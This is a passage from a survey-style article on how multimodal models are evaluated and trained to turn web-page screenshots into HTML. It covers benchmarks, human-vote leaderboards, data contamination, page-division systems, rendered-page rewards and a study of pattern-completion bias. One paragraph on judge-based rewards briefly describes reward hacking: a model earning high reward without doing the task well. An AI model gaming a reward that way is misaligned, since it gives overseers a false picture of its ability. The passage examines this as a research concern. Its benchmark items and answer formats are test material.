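Training on practice pages makes a high score weaker evidence of general ability. If two models score 70 on Design2Code, one may have got there through broad skill in vision and programming, and the other through hundreds of thousands of practice pages. Only the first is likely to do well on an unfamiliar task. Outsiders usually can't tell which case applies to a commercial model because, as Sun and colleagues note, the makers keep their data and training methods closed.

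Training on these tasks may also improve more general abilities. *GLM-5V-Turbo* reports that adding pairs of images and drawing code to pretraining helped with science and math problems, and that practice on single web pages can support longer coding tasks. It gives no figures for either effect, so they can't be compared with the 17 points and 4 points above. The pretraining experiments with charts and geometry in the section on Pix2Struct also suggest a general benefit, but there too the gain in redrawing images was much larger than the gain in perception.

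### Votes on Arena

Arena ranks AI models by public vote rather than on a fixed test set, asking people which of two results they prefer. It lists an Image-to-WebDev leaderboard separately from WebDev, its general leaderboard for web development (Arena, 2026).

The voting began with WebDev. As Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, in *WebDev Arena*, describe it, a user submits a request, two models each build a web app, and the community votes on the results. The service picks the two models at random and runs both apps side by side, according to Willison, in *WebDev Arena*, a blog post about the launch. Voters thus see working apps, where a screenshot comparison would show them only still pictures. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* adds that the models are anonymous and that the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best explain all the votes. On the scale customary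 for such boards, the chance that model A beats model B is:

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. On June 19, 2026, the WebDev board held 391,241 votes on 90 models. Among the models that Arena listed as the best for their price, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating, 1,654, followed by Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 1,593. By the formula, voters would prefer Claude Fable 5 in about 59% of direct comparisons between the two.

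These ratings do not carry over to the image board. Daily News' *Code Arena Launches Image-to-WebDev Leaderboard for AI Code Generation*, a short item on an aggregator, describes this newer board, where models turn a screenshot of an interface into a working app and people again vote between anonymous results. It reports that Claude models led but gives no ratings.

Arena sorted more than 250,000 WebDev requests into seven overlapping categories and found that model rankings differ from one category to another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stood out in games and simulations, while Meta's Muse Spark did well on reference-based design, which asks for something modeled on a known product or interface. About 29% of requests are of this kind. One asked for a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows, which a model can build from what it learned about Windows 95 in training, without a picture.

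Arena's requests keep changing, so developers can't train on the exact test, as they could with Design2Code. But people vote for the app they like better, so a faithful copy may lose to a prettier one, just as many original pages lost to GPT-4V's copies. Voters also choose the tasks, so a rating depends on the mix of requests as well as the models' skill.

### Have the models seen the pages?

The pages in Design2Code are public and come from C4, one of the most widely used corpora for training language models, so a model may have seen some of them before. C4 keeps only the text of each page, so training on it could expose a model to the words but not the HTML. Other collections include the code. WebCode2M and *UI2Code^N* both gathered training pages through Common Crawl, the archive behind C4, and anyone can download the Design2Code test set itself.

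A model that cannot quite read a blurred sentence may complete it from memory, which would raise both its Block-Match and text scores and be hard to notice. Recalling the whole page is less likely, because the original code averages more than 30,000 tokens and Si and colleagues rewrote the links and images in the crawled pages.

Developers take some precautions against overlap between training and test data. *UI2Code^N* states that the data for its reinforcement learning stage does not overlap with the benchmarks, but this statement does not cover the earlier stages. Sun and colleagues used WebCode2M for both training and testing, and removed every training example whose instruction shared a long run of words with a test instruction. This kind of filter works for written requests, but in a screenshot-to-code task the instruction may be the same for every page, and comparing instructions does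 not detect overlap between the screenshots.

Neither group measured how much memory contributes to a score. The closest evidence comes from *CodeMMR* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests a system that searches a collection for code similar to a given image and passes the results to the model. On a subset of WebCode2M's test pages, this raised visual accuracy by 9.4 points over the same model without the search. A model that has seen many similar pages in training may benefit in the same way. The experiment cannot show how much such pages contribute to current scores, because the system gave the model the related code directly.

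A direct test would compare equally difficult pages from before and after a model's training cutoff. Image2Struct's method of collecting only recent pages would supply the later pages, but someone would have to repeat the collection for every new generation of models.

### Is there room left at the top?

GLM-5V-Turbo scores 94.8%, so only 25 of the 484 pages fall below the pass mark. A gain of one point is about five more pages, which a few odd ratings by the judge could produce. On the average of the five measures, models two years apart differ by 4 points. Design2Code no longer separates strong models well by either score.

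Harder pages bring the scores down. The developers of *UI2Code^N* considered existing benchmarks relatively simple and collected 115 more complex pages from the live web, called UI2Code-Real. These are the pass rates:

| Model | Design2Code | UI2Code-Real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.9 | 67.2 |
| UI2Code^N (9 billion parameters) | 88.6 | 76.5 |

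The drop of 12 to 22 points shows that the task was far from solved for these models. Some of the drop could also reflect memory of the older pages, since the two sets differ in both difficulty and origin. The three commercial models are less than 2 points apart on these harder pages, compared with 7 points on Design2Code. The specialist, which was trained on other real web pages, leads by 8 points on a benchmark its own developers built.

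A page can also pass or nearly pass with much still wrong. Sun and colleagues describe a generated page with the right content and colors whose footer sits in the middle of the page, overlapping a section about services and cutting off a button. A judge that gave one overall score rated it 78 out of 100, two points below the usual pass mark and higher than about four-fifths of the pages in the collection. On a checklist written for that page, covering only what was visible in the picture, it scored 0.18 out of 1.

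## Experiments that help the model: supplied text, divided pages and visual feedback

Doing part of the task for a model and checking whether its score rises can help show which skill is limiting it. A low score alone does not show this. If a model copies the Plans page poorly from the screenshot alone but well when it also receives the wording, handling the text was holding it back. If its score stays the same, the model may already have had the skill, or it may be unable to use the help. Many kinds of help also supply more than one thing at once.

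### Supplying the text

Si and colleagues tested this with text-augmented prompting. They extracted all the text from the original page and put it in the prompt along with the screenshot. They point out that people who want a web page often know what it should say and only need someone to write the code. They also tried self-revision, in which the model sees its own page next to the original and tries to improve its code. These are the Block-Match scores:

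| Pages | Model | Direct prompting | With the text | After self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | GPT-4o | 93.0 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Main set | Claude 3 Opus | 90.2 | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Main set | GPT-4V | 85.8 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| Main set | Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 80.2 | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| Main set | LLaVA 1.6-7B | 50.4 | 68.4 | 62.6 |
| Main set | Idefics2-8B | 46.7 | 23.6 | 12.3 |
| Main set | DeepSeek-VL-7B | 39.7 | 66.1 | 30.1 |
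| HARD | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.3 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| HARD | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.7 | 75.1 | 71.9 |
| HARD | Claude 3 Opus | 57.1 | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| HARD | GPT-4o | 56.6 | 67.7 | 72.1 |

Supplying the text helped the weak models most on the main set, except for Idefics2. GPT-4o gained nothing on the main set but 11 points on the HARD pages. So whether text limits a model's performance depends on the page as well as the model.

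The supplied text also lists what the page contains, so a large gain doesn't necessarily mean that a model was bad at OCR. On the Plans page, if a model overlooked the Pro card, its prompt would now include "Pro" and "$20 a month", which would show that something was missing.

This list seems to have mattered, because Block-Match falls mainly when whole blocks go unmatched, and a misread letter or digit hardly affects it. DeepSeek-VL's gain of 26 points must therefore come mostly from whole blocks. Its text score also rose, from 77.0 to 93.4, so the supplied text probably fixed both omissions and misreadings, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. Supplying only the number of text blocks in each part of the page could help separate them, because the model would get the list without the wording.

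Si and colleagues hoped a model that did not have to do OCR would concentrate on layout. The position scores show little sign of this. On the main set, they fell by 1.0 for GPT-4o, 2.0 for Claude 3 Opus and 1.9 for Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. The position score covers only matched blocks, though, so the newly recovered blocks may have lowered it because they were the hardest to place.

Si and colleagues tested six models on the HARD pages, and supplying the text narrowed the gap between the best and worst from 15.7 points to 7.4. No model scored above 75.1, even with every word of the page in its prompt. Something other than reading, perhaps a tendency to shorten long answers, caused the remaining loss.

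### Showing the model its own page

For self-revision, the model receives the reference screenshot, a screenshot of its first attempt and the code of that attempt. The first attempt comes from text-augmented prompting, so the fair comparison is with the "With the text" column. By that comparison, self-revision lowered Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision's score by 0.7 points. The revised score is still 3.9 points higher than with direct prompting, but all of that gain comes from the supplied text.

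By this comparison, only GPT-4o on the HARD pages clearly benefited. Its Block-Match rose by 4.4 points and its position score by 3.6. GPT-4V gained 1.2 points on the main set, while on the HARD pages Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 3.2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 2.5. Revision could still improve individual pages a great deal. On one, it restored missing elements and raised Block-Match from 0.48 to 1.00.

The open models did much worse, and their text scores suggest that they often failed to produce a usable page when the prompt contained two screenshots and a block of code. The program discards pairs of text that are less than half similar, so a page with any matched text scores at least 50. DeepSeek-VL averaged 38.9 after self-revision, so at least 22% of its pages must have had no matched text and scored zero. For Idefics2, which averaged 22.6, the share is at least 54%. It is therefore hard to tell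 from these results whether the models could see the differences.

Human annotators also compared some of these pages and found that both kinds of help improved GPT-4V's pages, but neither made a substantial difference to GPT-4o's. Si and colleagues suggest that revising is harder than copying supplied text because the model has to detect a difference between two images and then find the code responsible. *From Visual Widgets to UI Code* (2026) still lists turning a visible difference into a precise edit as a challenge.

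### Dividing the page

If long pages overwhelm a model, it may do better with one part at a time. *Divide-and-Conquer* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first examined what GPT-4o gets wrong with direct prompting. Two graduate students checked each of 1,699 elements from 12 popular websites, including Amazon and Facebook. GPT-4o left out 1,450 of them (85%), misplaced 216, distorted 44 and reproduced only 40 correctly. The standard was strict, since any difference that either student described counted as an error. Sites also ranged from 4 to 434 elements, so a few long ones dominate the total. Even so, the result differs sharply from GPT-4o's Block-Match of 93.0 on Design2Code.

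They then cropped the screenshot to each missing element and asked GPT-4o for that element alone. It produced the missing content, so it was able to read and code these elements. For distorted and misplaced elements, cropping raised the average CLIP similarity only from 73.7% to 76.0%. Cropping keeps small text from being shrunk and also shortens the answer the model has to write. The test doesn't show which of these mattered.

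Wan and colleagues built a system called DCGen on this finding. It works in two stages:

1. **Division.** DCGen scans a grayscale copy of the screenshot for lines that separate sections. A line can be a visible border or the edge of a blank strip. The brightness must change by more than 45 steps out of 255 across more than 90% of the row. DCGen cuts the page along these lines, then looks for vertical lines within each piece, and so on to a set depth, which was two in the experiments.
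2. **Assembly.** A multimodal model writes code for each of the smallest pieces. It then merges them step by step, each time with a picture of the larger section that they belong to. The last step combines everything into a complete page.

DCGen would not divide the Plans page, so the model would receive the whole screenshot, as with direct prompting. Light gray differs from white by 44 steps, just below the threshold, and the cards cover at most 75% of the window's width. A dark footer across the full width of the page would trigger a cut.

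DCGen improved on the prompting methods Wan and colleagues compared it with, but the size of the gain is unclear. For large images, the abstract reports gains of up to 15% in visual similarity and 8% in code similarity, while the introduction reverses the two figures. DCGen can use up to three times as many output tokens as a single request.

DCGen's final prompt contains draft code for every part of the page, including its text. The method thus resembles text-augmented prompting, except that the model itself reads the text from smaller images. The gain probably does not come from extra room for the answer, because the final step must still write the whole page within the same 8,192-token limit as direct prompting.

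After a page is divided, its pieces have to be put back together. *MLLM-Based UI2Code Automation Guided by UI Layout Information* criticizes DCGen for leaving this to a model, arguing that text is a poor way to describe a layout. Its own system uses a program to join the pieces according to a tree of the layout. *ComUICoder* (2026) shows pages that DCGen and similar systems cut into too many pieces, causing overlapping elements and jumbled footers. The developers of a competing system chose these examples, but the examples illustrate how help with one skill can make another more demanding.

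### Finding the regions before writing the code

Later systems divide the page by meaning, not by changes in brightness. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenCoder*, split the work into three stages:

- **Grounding.** A multimodal model answers questions such as "Where is the sidebar?" and returns a box for the sidebar, the header and the navigation bar. The largest remaining rectangle becomes the main content.
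- **Planning.** Simple rules arrange these boxes into a tree. Each region gets a position and size as percentages of the page, and a grid inside it holds smaller parts.
- **Generation.** The model writes code for each region from a prompt that describes the region and its place in the layout. A program then joins the pieces.

The system can also cut photographs and icons out of the screenshot and paste them into the page in place of gray boxes.

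Jiang and colleagues tested the system on 3,000 pages of their own, using the Design2Code measures. Qwen2.5-VL, the model inside the system, scored 70.7 on Block-Match by itself and 75.5 with the three stages. Its position score rose much more, from 69.3 to 84.0. The larger rise fits the idea that layout was the model's main weakness, but the planning stage also copies the positions of the largest regions almost directly from the screenshot. Jiang and colleagues did not test the stages separately, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

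They also used the system to produce training data for Qwen2.5-VL. The training ended with reinforcement learning, using a reward that combined Block-Match, text and position, three of the five measures in the test. The trained model, which seems to work without the separate stages, reached 82.5 on position. Most of the improvement therefore did not require dividing the work into stages when the model was used.

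*DOne* does test its components separately. Its system also has three:

- **Layout segmentation.** A detector trained on 30,000 annotated designs draws boxes around the main sections of a page.
- **Element detection.** Two other detectors find individual elements, one specializing in large elements such as sidebars and the other in small ones such as icons. The system saves a cropped picture of each.
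- **Layout plan.** A multimodal model writes an outline of the page as structured data, with each element inside its section. It then writes the code from this outline.

The 200 test pages have an average of 14 visual elements each, compared with fewer than 3 in Design2Code. The table shows what each component added to one-pass generation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the method to one-pass generation.

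| Help | CLIP similarity | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6475 | – |
| Layout segmentation | 0.7226 | 70.1% |
| Element detection | 0.6975 | 65.6% |
| Layout plan | 0.6615 | 55.4% |
| All three | 0.7435 | 72.3% |

Layout segmentation alone provides 78% of the full gain in CLIP similarity, while an outline written without the detectors' help adds little. The model seems to have had more trouble seeing how the page was divided than organizing what it saw. The gain from element detection is less informative about the model's abilities, because the detector supplies cropped pictures, including photographs that the model could not recover from a screenshot by writing better HTML.

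The detailed measures are harder to interpret. On 50 of the pages, DOne's Block-Match was 0.31, slightly below DCGen's 0.32. Its color score was 0.46, while the other methods scored between 0.03 and 0.06. By the usual formula, a score of 0.05 means that the text colors on the original and generated pages differ almost as much as black and white. Errors that large would be obvious, so *DOne* must calculate the score differently, or something went wrong.

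When the developers and designers chose the best of four copies, DOne received 58.6% of their votes and one-pass generation 15.5%. DCGen received only 2.6%, although it had beaten one-pass generation on CLIP similarity and with the GPT-4o judge. Voting only for the best copy disadvantages a method that often comes second, but the gap is wide.

### Rewarding the rendered page

DCGen, ScreenCoder and DOne help the model while it works on a page. Researchers can also use feedback from the rendered page in training, so that the model writes better pages without such help. Browser rendering is not differentiable, so a training program cannot directly calculate how a small change to the model would alter the picture. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, with a score for the rendered page as the reward.

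*UI2Code^N* bases its reward on pairwise comparisons within a group of candidate pages. A candidate that does not render receives −1. When the task is to improve an existing page, a candidate that the judge rates below the previous version receives 0. Each remaining candidate receives 1 point, plus 1 for every other remaining candidate it beats and ½ for every tie.

Suppose the model writes four revisions of a copy of the Plans page. One fails to render, and another is worse than the copy it started from. Of the remaining two, one has the right width for the Plus card and beats the other. The rewards are −1, 0, 2 and 1. Training uses each candidate's distance from the group's average:

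```
advantage = (reward − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the best revision gets an advantage of 1.34 and the broken one gets −1.34. The update raises the probability of the best revision and lowers that of the broken one.

The UI2Code^N paper compares this reward with simpler ones, each starting from the same partly trained model. Rewarding CLIP similarity made the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. CLIP similarity misses many visible errors, so a model can raise it without making a better copy. Having a multimodal judge score each page separately brought moderate gains, and comparing pages brought the largest. Including real pages in the training data also helped, especially on tests with real pages.

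A reward from a judge carries a risk of reward hacking, where the model earns a high reward without doing the task well. Zhang and colleagues call this the central obstacle for this line of research. The results for UI2Code^N are somewhat reassuring, because reinforcement learning also raised Block-Match, which was not part of the reward, by 1.9 points and the position score by 2.1. These gains are much smaller than the 9.3-point gain in the judge's pass rate.

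*Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (Dong, 2026) aims to make the feedback more specific, since a single reward for a page does not indicate which line of code caused a problem. The method uses two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with the same parameters, a student and a teacher. The student receives only the task and writes the code. The teacher also receives the student's rendered page and a table of its defects. At each position in the student's code, the teacher computes its own probability for each possible token, without writing a new page. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

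In a copy of the Plans page, the student might write `width: 100%` for the Plus card. A teacher that notices the narrow card in the rendering would give `120%` a higher probability at that point, and the student would learn from the difference. To concentrate on such places, the method traces each defect to the HTML element that produced it and gives the code for that element more weight:

```
weight = 1 + (α − 1) · (overlap between the element and the defect)
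reward = (1 if the page renders, otherwise 0) × (weighted share of measures passed)
```

Here α is a setting that determines how strongly defects count. With α = 3, code for an element that half overlaps a defect has a weight of 2. The reward in the second line adds a score for the whole page, based on the five Design2Code measures. Dong compared several ways of training the same starting model on the same pages, WebSight's synthetic ones and WebCode2M's real ones:

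| Training | Block-Match | Position | Average of five measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
| Worked examples | 59.6 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| Teacher that sees the original code | 62.3 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| Reward for the whole page | 64.5 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| Visual teacher and reward | 69.7 | 82.4 | 82.6 |

The full method raised Block-Match by 19.5 points, but ordinary training on worked examples already provided about half of that. The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, where the visual teacher adds 5.2 points of Block-Match and 3.7 points of position, which are large gains for layout and completeness. Dong's comparison does not test the visual teacher without the reward, or a visual teacher that weights all code equally, so we don't know how much tracing defects to their source contributes.

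The reward is also built from the same measures as the test, so the higher scores show that the training worked as intended but are weak evidence that the model sees better in general. The starting score is surprisingly low. It matches that of LLaVA 1.6-7B, a much older model, which suggests that Dong's setup may have limited the untrained model. Even 69.7 is below the 80.2 that Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision reached with direct prompting.

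### What a one-shot score misses

Dong's trained model writes a page once, without seeing the result. Most benchmarks test models this way and produce what are called one-shot scores. Developers, however, look at a page in the browser and correct it, and a model with browser access can do the same.

UI2Code^N was trained for this loop. It drafts a page, renders it, compares the rendering with the original and rewrites the code, for as many rounds as the user allows. On real pages, the share that passed the judge rose from 66% with one round to 68%, 70%, 73% and 74% with five. On synthetic pages, it rose from 92% to 97% with the second round and then stopped rising. The 66% is well below the one-shot pass rate of 76.5% on UI2Code-Real, so the two figures probably come from different runs or selections of pages, and only the rise within each series is informative.

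To measure revision separately, the developers of UI2Code^N gave each model an existing copy of a page to improve. A revision counts as a success if a judge prefers it to the starting copy. The table shows how often models succeeded on 100 real and 100 synthetic pages, next to their one-shot pass rates on Design2Code:

| Model | Design2Code, one-shot | Improving real pages | Improving synthetic pages |
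|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 85 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5 | 74 | 68 |
| UI2Code^N | 88.6 | 80 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.9 | 81 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 17 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 63.8 | 65 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 26 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash writes better first drafts than o4-mini but rarely improves a page, while o4-mini does so about two-thirds of the time. The one-shot scores don't show this difference. GPT-4o's low rate is consistent with its small gains from self-revision on Design2Code's main set. The test is easier to pass than it may appear, because any clear improvement counts. UI2Code^N improved 80% of the real pages, but four additional rounds raised the share of pages reaching the pass mark by only 8 percentage points, so most revisions probably fixed something small.

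The same paper compares this approach with dividing pages, supposedly on the HARD pages. DCGen passed the judge on 45.0% of pages with about 7,600 tokens per page, ScreenCoder on 80.0% with about 4,600, and UI2Code^N on 88.6% with about 2,600. The first two percentages are consistent with the 80 HARD pages, but the third is probably UI2Code^N's score on the main set, so its advantage over ScreenCoder is uncertain.

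For a model that can check its work, a one-shot score measures only the first draft. How much the model can improve on that draft depends on the kind of error. A model with pattern-completion bias may have measured the Plus card correctly and still written `100%`. Its rendering would show a card that is 80 pixels too narrow, which the model has a good chance of noticing. If it instead misread a blurred "$9" as "$8", it would check its "$8" against the same blurred digit and might well misread it again. Two models with equal one-shot scores could therefore produce very different pages after a few rounds, depending on which of these errors they make.

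## Experiments that isolate a single skill

To find out which skill fails when a model copies a page, some researchers have changed only one detail of the page and asked models for that detail alone. Others have written separate tests for seeing, coding and converting, which lets researchers check whether models that do well on these tests also do well at copying a whole page.

### One missing value

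Nguyen and colleagues built their benchmark for pattern-completion bias from Design2Code's 484 pages. They kept the 30 pages that had clear repeated structures and were not dominated by blue image placeholders. On each page they chose one stack of cards and one series of text items that shared a font size, such as a navigation menu. They then changed a single card's width or a single item's font size to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120% of the original. The changed element was the first, the middle or the last in its series, which makes 24 variants per page. They rendered each variant twice, once normally and once with eight opaque rectangles scattered over it, for a total of 1,440 screenshots.

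The Plus card would be one of these cases: a middle card at 120%. In the benchmark's format, a model would receive the screenshot of the Plans page with code like this:

```html
<div class="card" style="width:100%"><h2>Basic</h2> ... </div>
<div class="card" style="width:__"><h2>Plus</h2> ... </div>
<div class="card" style="width:100%"><h2>Pro</h2> ... </div>
```

The prompt tells the model where the cards are and asks for the missing value, which must be a percentage divisible by 10. The correct answer is `120%`. An answer of `100%`, which matches the neighboring cards, counts toward the bias rate, and any other answer, such as `110%`, is a separate kind of error. The model does not have to transcribe text, plan a layout or write a page, so trouble with those tasks cannot explain a wrong answer.

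In late March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues gave the test to five commercial models. These are the results for the 720 screenshots without rectangles, in percent:

| Model | Cards: correct | Cards: answered 100% | Text: correct | Text: answered 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-5.3 | 68.61 | 26.39 | 13.89 | 70.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.44 | 81.94 | 0.83 | 96.11 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 8.33 | 69.44 | 10.28 | 66.94 |
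| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.06 | 83.33 | 8.89 | 79.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.39 | 87.78 | 5.56 | 88.06 |
| Mean | 21.17 | 69.78 | 7.89 | 80.22 |

Someone who knew that the value had changed and guessed among the four possible sizes would be right 25% of the time, which is better than either mean. The models did not have this information, and most of them defaulted to 100%.

The mean for cards also depends heavily on Codex-5.3, since the other four models average 9.3%. Nguyen and colleagues class both Codex-5.3 and Opus 4.6 as specialized for code, but these two had the best and the worst accuracy on cards, so coding ability does not explain the difference. In about a fifth of cases, on both cards and text, ChatGPT-5.3 made a different mistake from the other models by giving a wrong value other than 100%.

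### What made the change easier to recover

Larger changes were easier. The table shows the means of the five models for each size:

| Changed to | Cards: correct | Cards: answered 100% | Text: correct | Text: answered 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34.7 | 50.7 | 16.2 | 69.8 |
| 90% | 23.6 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| 110% | 11.6 | 82.2 | 2.2 | 87.4 |
| 120% | 14.9 | 76.9 | 8.7 | 75.6 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the whole pattern to saliency, meaning how easily the changed element stands out. If a card is 10% too wide and its neighbors are 400 pixels wide, it sticks out by 40 pixels, whereas 16-pixel text that is 10% too large grows by only 1.6 pixels.

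Saliency does not obviously explain why wide cards were harder than narrow ones. Both Claude models missed all 90 cards widened to 120%, the Plus card's width, but recovered a fifth of those narrowed to 80%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that enlargement is harder to see. Another possible reason is that models have rarely seen widths above 100%, because they make a card overflow its container, which is usually a mistake in ordinary code. Font sizes above 100% are common, and enlarged text was about as hard as shrunken text. This fits the second explanation, although the experiment did not test it.

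Position mattered less. Models answered "100%" for 61.67% of changed cards in the middle of a stack and for 73.83% of those at either end. A middle card has normal cards on both sides, which makes the comparison easier. Gemini 3 Flash benefited most, recovering 29.17% of middle cards but only 3.33% of first cards.

The irrelevant rectangles cover less than 2% of a 1,000 × 1,400 screenshot, but they raised the mean bias rate by 4.11 points on cards and 1.84 on text. The increase was largest for Gemini 3 Flash on cards, at 9.44 points, while ChatGPT-5.3's bias on cards fell slightly.

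Longer reasoning was associated with less bias, up to a point. Reasoning token counts were available only for OpenAI's two models. ChatGPT-5.3 used no reasoning tokens on 806 of the 1,440 screenshots, and it answered "100%" on 93.2% of those. That share fell to 40.8% when it used about 64 reasoning tokens and was nearly the same at about 149. Codex-5.3 answered "100%" in 78.1% of the cases where it reasoned least and in about 40% of those where it used 200 tokens or more. Its accuracy peaked at 47.5% and did not improve with the longest reasoning.

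The models set their own reasoning length, so these figures do not prove that reasoning reduces the bias. A model may reason longer because it has already detected an odd card. Running the same screenshots with reasoning switched off and on would test whether reasoning itself reduces the bias.

### Three ways to arrive at 100%

The Claude and Gemini models sometimes wrote an explanation along with their answer. Nguyen and colleagues collected all 237 explanations that accompanied an answer of 100% and had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, sort them into three groups:

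- In 26.2%, the model argued from the code alone. On the Plans page, such an explanation would point out that the other two cards have `width:100%` and never mention the picture.
- In 59.1%, the model described the picture but reported that the changed element looked like its neighbors.
- In 14.8%, the model noted that the element looked different and answered 100% anyway. Opus 4.6, for example, estimated one card at about 80% of the full width, which was correct, and then settled on 100% to match the other cards.

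The sorting seems reliable, because GPT-5.4 mini agreed with hand labels on 29 of 30 explanations. It is much less certain that the 237 explanations are typical. By the published bias rates, the three models answered "100%" about 3,800 times, so only about 6% of those answers came with an explanation. Sonnet 4.6 wrote 192 of the 237, so the percentages mostly describe that model. Opus 4.6 overruled its own observation in 45.5% of its explanations, but that is only 10 of 22.

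The model also generates its explanations as text, so they may not reflect how it reached its answer. A model that has already chosen 100% could write that the card "looks consistent" to justify that answer. The 59.1% is therefore at best an upper limit on the share of cases in this sample where the model failed to detect the difference.

The three groups would need different remedies. A model that relies on the code needs a reason to use the image, and a model that reports no difference might benefit from an enlarged crop. A clearer instruction might help a model that disregards what it detects in the image, but the other two remedies would not.

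### When 100% is a sensible guess

The prompt's wording may have contributed to the error. It asks for the masked value "to recreate" the pattern in the page's design and names the pattern, such as a stack of four cards, so a model could take it as a request to make the cards match. This may explain some of the 14.8% that went against their own observation. Testing an instruction to reproduce the screenshot exactly, including any irregularities, would show how much of the bias depends on the wording.

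The code is also strong evidence in its own right. Repeated elements usually do share a value, and a model that cannot see clearly should give weight to that. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

```
odds of 120% against 100% = (odds before looking) × (how much better the picture fits 120%)
```

If 1 card in 100 differs from its neighbors, the odds that a given card differs are 1 to 99 before looking at the picture. If the picture fits a wide card 10 times better than a normal one, the odds become 10 to 99, and 100% is still the better answer. If it fits 1,000 times better, they become about 10 to 1 in favor of 120%. A menu item that is 1.6 pixels taller than the rest may be weak evidence, so answering 100% could be reasonable for a model that sees images imprecisely. A card that sticks out by 80 pixels is strong evidence. The results on cards are therefore harder to justify than those on text, particularly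 since Codex-5.3 recovered two-thirds of the widths from the same pictures and code.

The correct value in this benchmark was never 100%. Most cards on real pages match their neighbors, so the bias rate overstates how often a model would get an ordinary card wrong. The benchmark had no unchanged screenshots, which would have shown how often each model invents a difference. If Codex-5.3 often does this, its lead means less. When a card on a real page does differ, though, the difference tends to be deliberate, such as highlighting a plan that a company wants customers to choose.

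Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge further limits. All 30 pages come from Design2Code, and the changes affect only width and font size, not color, spacing or missing elements. The models had one attempt and no tools. Stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5, have come out since the test in March.

### The same tendency without any code

An earlier study, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), shows that models can favor a pattern even when no HTML suggests it. The study asked models neutral counting questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", about altered pictures of familiar subjects, including a bird with three legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes and a chessboard with one piece missing.

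Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On pictures with one detail changed, they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the familiar number that was correct for the unaltered version. The screenshot benchmark lacks this kind of control, which compares results on the same task with familiar and altered inputs.

Questions about legs and logos test knowledge from outside the picture, but one of the seven topics is closer to the Plus card. Vo and colleagues drew grids of 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 cells containing dots or tally marks, with the number in each cell rising from the edge to the center. They altered a single cell and asked the models how many marks it held. They invented the grids, so the models could not have memorized them. Accuracy was 22.44%, and 43.45% of the answers were the number that the surrounding cells implied.

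The models in the screenshot test answered "100%" more often than that, 69.78% of the time on cards. The tasks and models differ too much to attribute the gap to the code, but the grid results show that the HTML does not cause all of the bias.

Vo and colleagues also looked for where the information gets lost. When they removed the background from the pictures, mean accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, so the surroundings were triggering many of the familiar answers. They then trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, which process the image before the language model receives it. The classifier was right 95.26% of the time on the leg-counting pictures, so the encoded image contained information about the extra leg that the language model did not use. If the same holds for web pages, a model's encoder may have captured a difference between two cards even when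 the model reports none.

Other results are relevant to the objections to the screenshot test. Asking models to double-check their answers or rely only on the picture helped only slightly, which suggests that a better prompt would not remove the bias. Accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer and then declined, much like the plateau for ChatGPT-5.3 and Codex-5.3. Access to image tools improved OpenAI's o4-mini only from 23.18% to 25.08%, because it used them on just 29.66% of the questions. People under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures are hard for people too.

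### Separate scores for seeing, coding and matching

Lin and colleagues test the skills of screenshot-to-code generation one by one. Besides full conversion, WebUIBench has eight tasks, with 21,793 questions in total:

| Skill | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Seeing | identify the types of element on a page, name colors and styles, locate an element, read the text in a red box |
| Writing HTML | correct a syntax error, edit a snippet as instructed |
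| Matching picture and code | decide whether a snippet belongs to a screenshot, pick the right snippet from several |

The questions are short, and most answers come from the page's code. In the snippet test, for example, a program replaces one element in the correct code with an element from elsewhere on the page, and the model has to detect the change.

Lin and colleagues tested 29 models from around 2024 and report that scores on all three skills rise with scores on full conversion. The correlations with full conversion, calculated from their results, are 0.69 for seeing, 0.65 for writing HTML and 0.58 for matching. Squaring these values shows that the skills individually account for about 48%, 42% and 34% of the variation between models in full-conversion scores.

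Some of this is only because larger and newer models are better at everything. Among the 12 models that score at least 74 on full conversion, the correlation is 0.76 for seeing, 0.02 for writing HTML and −0.24 for matching. The sample is small and comes from a few model families, and choosing models by their conversion score distorts the correlations. A plausible reading is that a model needs a certain level of HTML skill, beyond which more HTML skill doesn't help but better vision does.

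Six of the 29 models show how far the parts and the whole can diverge. The column for seeing is the plain average of the four tasks, because the published averages divide the sum of four scores by five for all but one model:

| Model | Seeing | Writing HTML | Matching | Full conversion | Code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7 | 91.1 | 53.8 | 82.0 | 95.8% |
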